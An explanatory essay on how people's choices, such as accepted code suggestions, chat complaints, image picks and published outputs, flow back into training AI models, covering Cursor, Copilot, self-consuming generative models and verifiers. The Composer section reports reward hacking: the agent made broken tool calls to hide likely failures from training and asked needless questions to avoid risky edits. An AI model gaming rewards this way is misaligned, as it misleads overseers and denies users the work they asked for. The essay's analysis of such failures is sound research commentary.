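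Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot was then using a simpler method, a separate filter with eleven inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the filter's score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues preferred to train the Tab model itself, because it already has a detailed internal representation of the code. It can also learn to avoid bad suggestions instead of producing them for a filter to block.

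The policy gradient works only with fresh data because it averages over the current model's outputs. Suppose the old model offered line A nine times as often as line B, and the updated one offers them equally often. The old log contains nine responses to A for every response to B, so training on it would give A far too much influence. Reweighting the log wouldn't fully solve this, because it can't recover responses to suggestions the old model never made, just as it can't recover responses to suggestions a filter has hidden.

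Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements, and release a new model every few months.

### Better suggestions or fewer of them

Cursor reports that the resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate, but it gives no absolute rates. An acceptance rate can rise because suggestions improve or because the model withholds doubtful ones, and the two figures together give some idea of which happened.

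If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The main benefit is then fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79 suggestions in the same period and accept about 30 of them, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

Some of Cursor's suggestions probably improved, because withholding bad ones could explain almost all of the rise in the acceptance rate only if the filtering were perfect. If the new model had dropped 21% of the old suggestions, and programmers would have rejected every one of those, the rate would have risen by 27%. No real filter is that accurate. The cautious filter that Mozannar and colleagues tested on Copilot logs would have hidden a quarter of all suggestions, including 6% of the ones programmers accepted. The acceptance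 rate can't show whether Cursor's suggestions became more useful or just shorter and easier to agree with.

GitHub publishes the same two measures for three updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature similar to Cursor Tab. The last two columns below are calculated from the published changes, on the assumption that programmers gave each version the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion:

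| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions | Largest rise in the rate from withholding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% | +27% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% | None |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% | +23% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% | +32% |

The April update is the best evidence that suggestions improved, because Copilot showed more of them and programmers still accepted a larger share. The acceptance rate rose more after the May and November updates, but the number of accepted suggestions did not increase. GitHub made the May model show fewer suggestions after developers complained of too many, so the lower volume may be what they wanted.

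When GitHub refined this model, it had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions and used those grades as the reward, rather than users' acceptances. Acceptances still influenced the result, because GitHub tests promising versions on a small share of real requests and looks at the acceptance rate before deciding which to release. A company can select for acceptance this way even if its training data includes no record of what users accepted. GitHub tried nearly thirty versions over one summer without finding one good enough to replace the May model.

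GitHub's first attempt at the model also shows the limits of training on finished work. The engineers trained it on pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests leave out intermediate steps and abandoned edits, and contain almost no cases where the right action was to change nothing. GitHub got better results after recording volunteers as they edited.

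### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, its coding agent, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that the person directing an agent is much harder to simulate than the computer it works on. They therefore collect billions of tokens from real sessions, convert users' responses into rewards and update all of Composer's weights. Before releasing the new version, they test whether it has become worse at anything important.

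In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are again the company's own figures, with no margins of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints, since developers also complain about slow tools.

Composer also learned to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases:

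- Composer uses tools, for example to read files or run commands. The engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring more of them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed the fall and changed the reward.

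Both hacks follow from the arithmetic that makes Tab hold back doubtful suggestions. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of getting a hard task right. An attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so any action that scores zero is better. The engineers gave Tab a zero for showing nothing because they wanted it to stay silent when a suggestion was doubtful. They accidentally gave Composer a way to score zero too, even though people use Composer because they want the hard task done.

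Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, because people trying to finish a job will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. But the reward may not capture what users want. Users presumably minded the broken tool calls, but their displeasure couldn't affect training while the engineers were discarding those examples. The needless questions showed up in a statistic the team was already watching. A hack that users don't notice, such as code that looks right and fails months later, would count as a success because it would produce neither a complaint nor a deleted edit.

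The delay between an edit and the user's response will probably grow. Most users now respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. They describe this feedback as less frequent but clearer. Less frequent feedback also makes it harder to tell which of the agent's many steps helped or hurt the result. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes this problem in sessions of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and reports that the company now adds text feedback aimed at particular points in the session.

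### Learning from what users write next

Chatbot users often supply such feedback themselves, in their next message. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use this feedback to find which parts of an answer were wrong. They observe that a model can usually write a better answer after reading a complaint, so they train it to write that way before anyone complains.

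Suppose someone asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for one word. The method shows the model the original request again, this time with the objection attached as a future message. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through its old one and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token, which gives every token a score:

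score = log [P(token | conversation, follow-up, answer so far) / P(token | conversation, answer so far)]

If the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 50%, and gives it 5% after seeing the objection, the comma's score is log(0.1), or about −2.3. The score for "YES" stays near or above zero. A policy gradient uses these scores in place of the reward *R*, so training discourages the comma and the words after it without discouraging the correct answer. The researchers call this *self-distillation* because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

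Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, this training increases the user's hidden reward. The assumptions matter, as the noisy choice model does for acceptances, because the system still needs some account of how a complaint relates to what the person wants. For that, it uses whatever the model has already learned about complaints.

They trained on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of real chats that contain signs of feedback such as corrections and requests for revision. The conversations provided about 50,000 answers with follow-ups. The table shows benchmark scores for two open models, along with a test in which the larger one learned from a random sample of chats instead:

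| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After selected chats | After random chats | Qwen3-4B before | After selected chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
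| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on everything when it was trained on selected chats. The smaller one improved a lot on open-ended requests but got worse at maths and coding. The larger one also got worse at maths and coding when it was trained on random chats. Many of the changes are about a point or less, so they could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because it is easier for users to say that an answer is too long or too formal than to find the mistake in a proof.

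Training Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in the logs lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from imitation. Older and often weaker models had written those answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A company that treated every logged answer as a good example would train on many that users had complained about.

The logged answers also came from other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data weren't fresh in the sense Cursor requires. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the training. The follow-ups apparently still contain enough information to be useful, at least for a model that can interpret them.

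### Why chat feedback is noisy

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from similar data. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but little of it was positive. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would probably do better.

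Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for agreeing to something it should have refused. Training a model to repeat praised answers could therefore weaken its safeguards.

Liu and colleagues then tested several ways of learning from the feedback on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The simplest encouraged answers that drew praise and discouraged those that drew complaints. In the others, the small models learned from new answers by GPT-4o-mini, which either read the user's complaint first or didn't. These are the results for conversations from WildChat, the larger collection that WildFeedback comes from:

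| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

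Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it did much worse than ignoring the complaint. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which doesn't help when the user has already given full instructions. On WildBench, even random requests were more useful than criticised ones. Most of the improvement there came from learning from a stronger model, which doesn't require user feedback.

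The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Self-distillation also makes a narrower change. It adjusts the tokens a complaint relates to, whereas a new answer from another model also changes the wording, length and organisation.

### Which complaints should apply to everyone

One message can also contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose a customer asks for a one-page delivery plan and gets two pages. The customer replies, "One page, please, and nothing overnight. Also, what's the weather in Hull?" The first part applies to anyone who makes that request, the second is this customer's preference, and the third isn't about the plan. A company that trained a model on this message without separating the parts could teach it to avoid overnight deliveries for everyone.

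*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) has the model split each message into parts and sort them into three types. A *Fix* is something every valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as the one-page limit. A *Spec* is a refinement that fits the original request but that a valid answer could leave out, such as avoiding night work. Anything else is *Null*. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. If these proportions are roughly right, less than a fifth of what users write back should change how a model answers by default.

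The method, called SLIFT, then trains two small add-ons to the model. The first writes the answer, and learns from the Fix parts through self-distillation, with a penalty for changing other behaviour. The second learns from the Spec parts. It reads the request and the finished answer, then either leaves the answer alone or recommends a refinement. Null parts have no effect on training.

After training on real conversations, a model with 14 billion parameters improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Combining the Fix and Spec parts in one add-on lowered the IFEval and AlpacaEval scores by about two points each. Teaching the second add-on only to make changes, and never to leave an answer alone, lowered the IFEval score by 12 points. On new requests from the same source as the training data, SLIFT raised the model's win rate against the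 logged answers by only about one point, so separating the parts seems to help without making chat feedback a strong signal.

Li and colleagues also measured how much real feedback a model could use. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback met this standard in 50% of tasks with real users and 97% with simulated ones. Most of the gap remained after they matched the types of task. This gap is a good reason to give less weight to experiments with simulated users, including one in which Kleine Buening and colleagues' model adapted to a simulated person's style within 50 exchanges.

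Some users press "regenerate" instead of writing a follow-up. A company could use the *retry rate*, the share of answers that users regenerate, as a negative reward. But suppose 100 people receive one answer, and 10 retry while 90 carry on. Another 100 receive a different answer, and 5 retry, 60 carry on and 35 leave. The second answer has the lower retry rate, even though it drove away about a third of its readers. Users of a companion chatbot may also retry until the character tells them what they hoped to hear, so penalizing retries could reward flattery.

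### Whose choices enter the logs

Providers differ in whether they train on personal accounts by default or ask first. The table summarises GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*:

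| Provider | Does it train on personal accounts? | Does it train on business accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic (Claude) | If the user allows it | Separate terms apply |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Separate terms may apply |
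| Cursor | Yes, if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

Default settings and consent are sometimes hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude. In March 2025, Google's activity setting was on by default for adults.

Of these companies, GitHub is the most explicit about collecting selection signals, including outputs that the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, movement between files, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reports that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. Under the other policies, a company may train on conversations, but it could do so by turning reactions into rewards, imitating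 good answers or having people write better ones. Google's reviewers, for example, rate a sample of chats and suggest improved responses.

Rating an answer can let a company use much more than the rating. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Google may use the last 24 hours of chats when someone sends feedback with "Keep activity" off. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

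These rules affect what a model can learn about people, because the logs don't represent all users equally. A coding tool's logs may include every suggestion accepted by a student on a free plan but none accepted by an engineer at a large firm. If the student accepts code that the engineer would reject, retraining will move the tool towards the student's standards for both of them. People who rate answers also have more influence than people who opt out and don't rate any.

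The delay before a choice takes effect ranges from hours to years. Cursor's two systems respond the same day. Copilot's next edit suggestions went from May to November without a new model, and a chatbot user usually has to wait for a release that may be months away. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. A complaint about one model's answers could therefore help train a model several generations later that may no longer make the same mistake. If a user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using their chats in future training but doesn't remove them from training already in progress or from finished models.

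## When adopted outputs return through public data

Privacy settings cover only what a provider collects from its own users. Once someone publishes an AI output, any developer, including the provider's competitors, can copy it from the web and train on it. This is the slowest of the three routes, because someone must publish the output and a crawler must collect it before a developer can train and release a new model. It still carries a selection signal, since people tend to publish the outputs they like.

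### Four images, one survivor

The best-documented case comes from Midjourney, an image generator that people used through a public channel on the chat platform Discord. A user typed a description, got four images and asked for a larger version of the one they preferred. For *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded about 4.7 million of these images with their descriptions, to test how well other models understand generated pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that only enlarged images entered the dataset.

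The dataset has about 2.7 images for each distinct description, so some users presumably enlarged more than one of the four images in a set or ran the same description again.

Other teams now use the collection. For example, *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025) lists it among the data for training and evaluating an image model. A Midjourney user's click can therefore influence a model built by people with no connection to Midjourney.

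### What repeated picking does to a model

Ferbach and colleagues asked what would happen if this cycle kept repeating. Each round of their mathematical model has three steps:

1. The current AI model generates *K* outputs.
2. A person picks one of them, following the noisy choice model.
3. A new AI model trains on the picks and replaces the old one.

Nobody calculates a reward in this process, and the new model gets no information about what people rejected. It only learns to imitate the picks. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(*r*), where *r* is the reward, rises anyway until the model produces only the outputs people like most. When *K* is very large, each round changes the share of an output like this:

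new share = old share × exp(*r*) / (the average of exp(*r*) over the current outputs)

Suppose half of a model's pictures are painterly and half are photographic, and exp(*r*) is 1.5 for painterly pictures and 1 for photographic ones. People shown one of each pick the painterly picture 60% of the time. If *K* is 2, a quarter of the pairs contain two painterly pictures and half contain one of each, so painterly pictures make up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55% of the picks. If *K* is very large, they make up 0.5 × 1.5 / 1.25 = 60%.

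| Candidates per choice | Painterly share after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 89% |
| 4, as on Midjourney | 58% | 96% |
| Very many | 60% | 98% |

In the last row, each round multiplies the odds of a painterly picture by 1.5, so ten rounds multiply them by about 58. A mild preference almost eliminates the photographic style, although 40% of people would still choose it over a painterly picture.

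This process is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on preferences. That method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With very many candidates, *t* rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as this method with a penalty weight of 1/*t*. One round corresponds to a weight of 1 and ten rounds to 0.1, so each round moves the model further from the original.

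The proof assumes that everyone's choices follow one fixed reward and that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. It also assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that some of the first model's outputs reach or come close to it. Picking can only make existing outputs more common, so a third style that people would love will never appear if the first model can't produce it. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative shares, while anything people like even slightly less disappears.

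Public data also contain work that no model produced. Suppose half of each round's training data is a fixed reference set, split evenly between the two styles, and the other half consists of picks from very many candidates. The painterly share *p* then settles where

*p* = 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5*p* / (1 + 0.5*p*)

which is about 59%. A model that had already reached 98% would return to the same level.

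Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that mixing in reference data still leaves the average of exp(*r*) above its starting level. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but only when picks make up a small part of the training data (less than a quarter with four candidates per choice).

A test of the theory used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a formula making the choices instead of people. When the formula favoured airplanes, the model ended up producing little else. A second formula favoured any picture that an automatic classifier could label confidently. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the model's output became steadily more uneven even though the formula singled out no class. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly even and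 the reward still rose.

### Hostile users, other models and drifting tastes

The basic result requires people to choose honestly, but they don't have to agree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) reports that the average still improves when choosers have different tastes. As with other pooled choices, the average can rise while one group's favourite style disappears.

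Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. The outcome depends on the *covariance* between the hired users' rewards and those of ordinary users. If it is positive, meaning the two groups tend to favour the same outputs, the model still improves for ordinary users. If it is negative, meaning they tend to favour opposite outputs, that improvement is no longer guaranteed.

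In the two-style example with very many candidates, suppose 20% of choosers always pick a photographic picture. The painterly share of the picks falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% in the first round and eventually settles at 40%, even though the other 80% of choosers lean towards painterly pictures.

Wei and Zhang tested a more elaborate attack on CIFAR-10 by reversing a carefully chosen 20% of simulated preferences. The model came to produce mostly the classes users liked least. Reversing random preferences did less damage, but the results varied a lot between runs. Adding real photographs moved the model towards the mix of classes in those photographs, not towards what users preferred, so reference data can limit the damage from dishonest choices but can't replace the missing honest ones.

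On the open web, models also train on each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that when models do this, extra human selection can make a model worse for its own users. In their example, a model that writes captions and a model that draws pictures learn from each other. People's picks push the captions toward what users like, the image model adapts to the new captions, and the caption model adapts to the new images. If this feedback is strong enough, the captions end up worse than before. Zhang and colleagues worked this out with a simple invented system and also ran experiments on small image and language models. Nobody has shown that models on the market affect each other this strongly.

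People's tastes may also change as they see more AI output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add a fourth step to the cycle: after each round, people's preferences move a little towards the model's average output. If the model trains only on the outputs people pick, any type of output can permanently take over if it starts out common enough and close enough to people's tastes. By the end, people's preferences match that type exactly. A survey at that point would show that users were getting what they wanted, but not whether the model had adapted to them or they had adapted to the model.

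With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point from every start. In a test on CIFAR-10, training only on images that simulated users picked raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users initially preferred airplanes. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to even from both starting points.

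This test gives little evidence about drifting tastes. The simulated users began with a clear favourite and their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the output per round, so the theory with fixed tastes predicts much the same winners. The proof also doesn't cover the stable case, because the simulated users chose so consistently that it would require picks to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. In the experiment they made up 10%. Wei and colleagues describe their condition as conservative, and the test suggests it is extremely conservative.

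These results differ in how much support they have:

| Situation | Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes, training only on picks | The most-liked outputs take over | Proof and small experiments |
| Fixed tastes, with reference data | Reward rises and some variety survives | Proof and small experiments |
| Some choosers are hostile | The model can move away from what users want | The proof shows that the guarantee fails, and small experiments show the decline |
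| Models train on each other's picks | More human selection can make a model worse | Proof, a worked example and small experiments |
| Tastes drift, training only on picks | An early favourite can take over permanently | Proof, with experiments that don't isolate the drift |
| Tastes drift, with reference data | The starting point stops mattering | Proof for tiny shares of picks, and small experiments for larger ones |

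### How much AI output is in public data

The reference data in these models stand for everything on the web that AI didn't write. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of how much of the web that still is. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and corrected for the errors of two AI-text detectors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained writing that AI had generated or edited. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

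AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least-connected group, mostly the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. About 6% of pages on American university and government domains contained it. A developer who prefers well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

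Other estimates are much lower. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' corresponding figure for English-language pages alone is 33%. Both teams used the same archive and had one detector in common. The difference probably comes mostly from what they count, since Bestvater and colleagues report pages that the detector flags as written or substantially edited by AI, without correcting for its errors. The true share is uncertain by a factor of about three.

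The share among new pages is higher, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has been the main author of about half of new English-language articles since early 2025.

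*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of projects on GitHub, the largest host of public code, showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, excluding changes by routine bots, agents made 1.6% of changes in the projects it scanned in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026. Both papers count only agents that leave a trace, such as a credit in the project's history. Code that a programmer accepts with the Tab key leaves no such trace, so the real share of AI-written code is probably higher.

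None of these figures measures how much of the material people selected. Visokay and colleagues count generated and edited text together, so a blog post that its author rewrote twice counts the same as one that a script published without anyone reading it. Ferbach and colleagues argue that people have curated much of the AI output on the web, but their evidence comes from collections of images. The best figure for code comes from the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, in which developers committed 59.4% of the code that agents wrote. There seems to be no comparable figure for web text.

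This gap matters because output that nobody selected doesn't reflect people's preferences. If a site publishes the first picture it gets, *K* is 1 and the painterly share stays at 50%. If people chose only a tenth of published pictures, each from very many candidates, and the rest were published without anyone looking at them, one round would move the share from 50% to 51%.

### What disappears on the way

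By the time an output reaches another developer, most of the evidence about the choice is gone, including the rejected outputs. Suppose 60% of the pictures in a crawl are painterly. The generator may have made equal numbers of painterly and other pictures, and people preferred the painterly ones. Or 60% of the generator's pictures may have been painterly, and people published a random selection. The crawl looks the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell whether it reflects what people wanted or what the generator made. Imitating the crawl will still pass on the preference, if there was one.

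A provider's log can link several choices to one account, but in crawled data, one person who published a thousand pictures may look like a thousand people who agree. Ferbach and colleagues also warn that the people choosing may be unrepresentative. They cite a set of rated AI images whose makers acknowledge that the raters came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds, and they think JourneyDB probably has a similar bias.

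The reason for publishing is usually missing too. Someone may enlarge a picture because it is beautiful, or because the model has drawn a hand with seven fingers and they want to show a friend. A business may publish an article because it brings visitors from search engines, even if nobody there enjoyed reading it. Cleaning the data can remove more context. Sun and colleagues deleted settings such as the Midjourney version from the descriptions. This made the descriptions easier for other models to use but removed a clue to which generator's outputs the user was choosing from.

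Developers can partly replace the missing alternatives. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) start with a published text and have a language model write a question that the text answers. The model then writes several new answers, and a reward model scores them using the published text as a guide. Training on the best and worst answers raised a small model's win rate on a standard test to 35.9%, compared with 26.6% for the same training method with ordinary prompts and no guide text.

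Tan and colleagues interpret the published text as evidence of its author's preferences. But the text also contains facts that help a small reward model recognise a correct answer, which could explain much of the gain. And the new answers aren't the alternatives the author rejected, so this method can't show why the author chose one draft over another.

### Model collapse without bad outputs

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models that train repeatedly on AI output. Rare content disappears first, and the outputs can eventually become distorted or repetitive. Researchers disagree about how likely this is in practice, since several studies have found that keeping enough real data in the training set prevents it.

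People can discard broken outputs before the next model trains on them. Wei and Zhang found that image quality didn't fall significantly during retraining, even when an attack had changed which classes the model produced. But selection adds another way to lose variety. A model that draws only flawless airplanes would pass a test of image quality, so developers would also have to measure variety.

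Selection also weakens a common remedy, which is to keep all the old data and add new outputs to it. Suppose the two-style model starts with a batch of real pictures split evenly between the styles, and each round adds a batch of the same size, picked from very many candidates. After ten rounds, the painterly share is about 69%, compared with 98% when each round replaces the old data. The share keeps rising because every new batch is more painterly than the collection it joins. Without selection, the expected share would stay at 50%.

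The web currently contains enough human work to keep this effect small. If 24% of the training data were outputs picked from very many candidates, and the rest stayed evenly split, the painterly share would settle at about 53%. If AI produced half the data, as Graphite estimates it does for new articles, the share would settle at about 59%. Both figures are probably too high for a preference this mild, since people choose from a few candidates at most and publish some outputs unread. They could be too low if human artists start to imitate the style they see most often, because the reference data would then drift too.

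## Selection by automatic checkers and selection by people

For some technical tasks, a program instead of a person can choose which outputs a later model learns from. Such a program, called a *verifier*, accepts or rejects outputs by a fixed rule. Examples include test suites for code and proof checkers for mathematics. A model trained on what a verifier accepts should learn less about people than one trained on what people accept. The difference depends on how many human choices went into the rule and the problems.

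### Training on what passes

The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the verifier discards the ones that fail. Developers train the model on the rest, then repeat the process with the improved model.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this loop in *STaR*. Their model wrote out its reasoning before answering a question, and they kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. The check covered only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer also went into the training data.

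The current form of selection by automatic checkers is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and a policy gradient, the method Cursor uses for Tab, makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Before this step, developers often subtract the average reward for the problem from each attempt's reward. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, each pass counts as 0.8 and each failure as −0.2. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

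*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made this approach widely known. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by comparing its maths answers with known ones and running its code on test cases. R1-Zero became much better at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the next model, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.

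### What each filter adds about people

Let θ stand for a person's preferences. A verifier keeps output *x* with probability *v*(*x*), which depends only on the output and the specification. A person keeps it with probability *a*(*x*, θ). Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | the verifier kept *x*) = P(θ) × *v*(*x*) / *v*(*x*) = P(θ)

P(θ | the person kept *x*) = P(θ) × *a*(*x*, θ) / (the average of *a*(*x*, θ) over every possible θ)

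In the first line, *v*(*x*) cancels because it does not depend on what the person wants. For example, if a verifier checks only that the haulage company's delivery plans respect the legal limits on drivers' hours, and a night plan passes, the probability that the user dislikes night work stays at 50%. The user's decision to accept or reject the plan would have changed that probability.

The verifier's rule can still contain information about people:

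information about θ in the loop = information in the problems and specification + information in the verdicts, given the problems and specification

For a verifier, the second term is zero, but the first may not be. If the company adds a rule against driving after 10 p.m. because its drivers hate night work, anyone who reads the rule can infer that preference, and checking any number of plans against the rule reveals nothing more.

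The two filters also change a model differently. Suppose a model writes four kinds of function to average a month's rainfall, in equal numbers. The tests include a month with no readings. A person choosing among the same functions never thinks of that case, and accepts 80% of readable functions and 40% of convoluted ones. If each new model reproduces its training data exactly, the shares become:

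| Kind of function | At the start | Verifier, after one or more rounds | Person, after one round | Person, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, handles the empty month | 25% | 50% | 33% | 48% |
| Convoluted, handles the empty month | 25% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Readable, crashes | 25% | 0% | 33% | 48% |
| Convoluted, crashes | 25% | 0% | 17% | 2% |

The verifier removes the crash without affecting style. The person's choices leave the crash in place and nearly remove one style, a loss of variety that human selection tends to cause. In practice, training on a verifier's choices can also favour some passing answers over others, but that depends on chance and the starting model, not on this person's preferences. The starting model may already have learned a good deal about human taste from the text it first trained on, and the verifier doesn't remove it.

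### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics comes closest to accepting and rejecting AI outputs without people. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them.

In November 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which is the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table, while the determinant needs only polynomially many.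 *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

Whether Lean accepts this proof doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but people chose the problem, and their choices show something about what they find interesting. *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog, reports that OpenAI released 722 papers in October that solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those given to its system, so the full list must have had more than 3,700 entries. A reader would learn a fair amount from that list about what mathematicians consider important, and the proofs wouldn't add to that.

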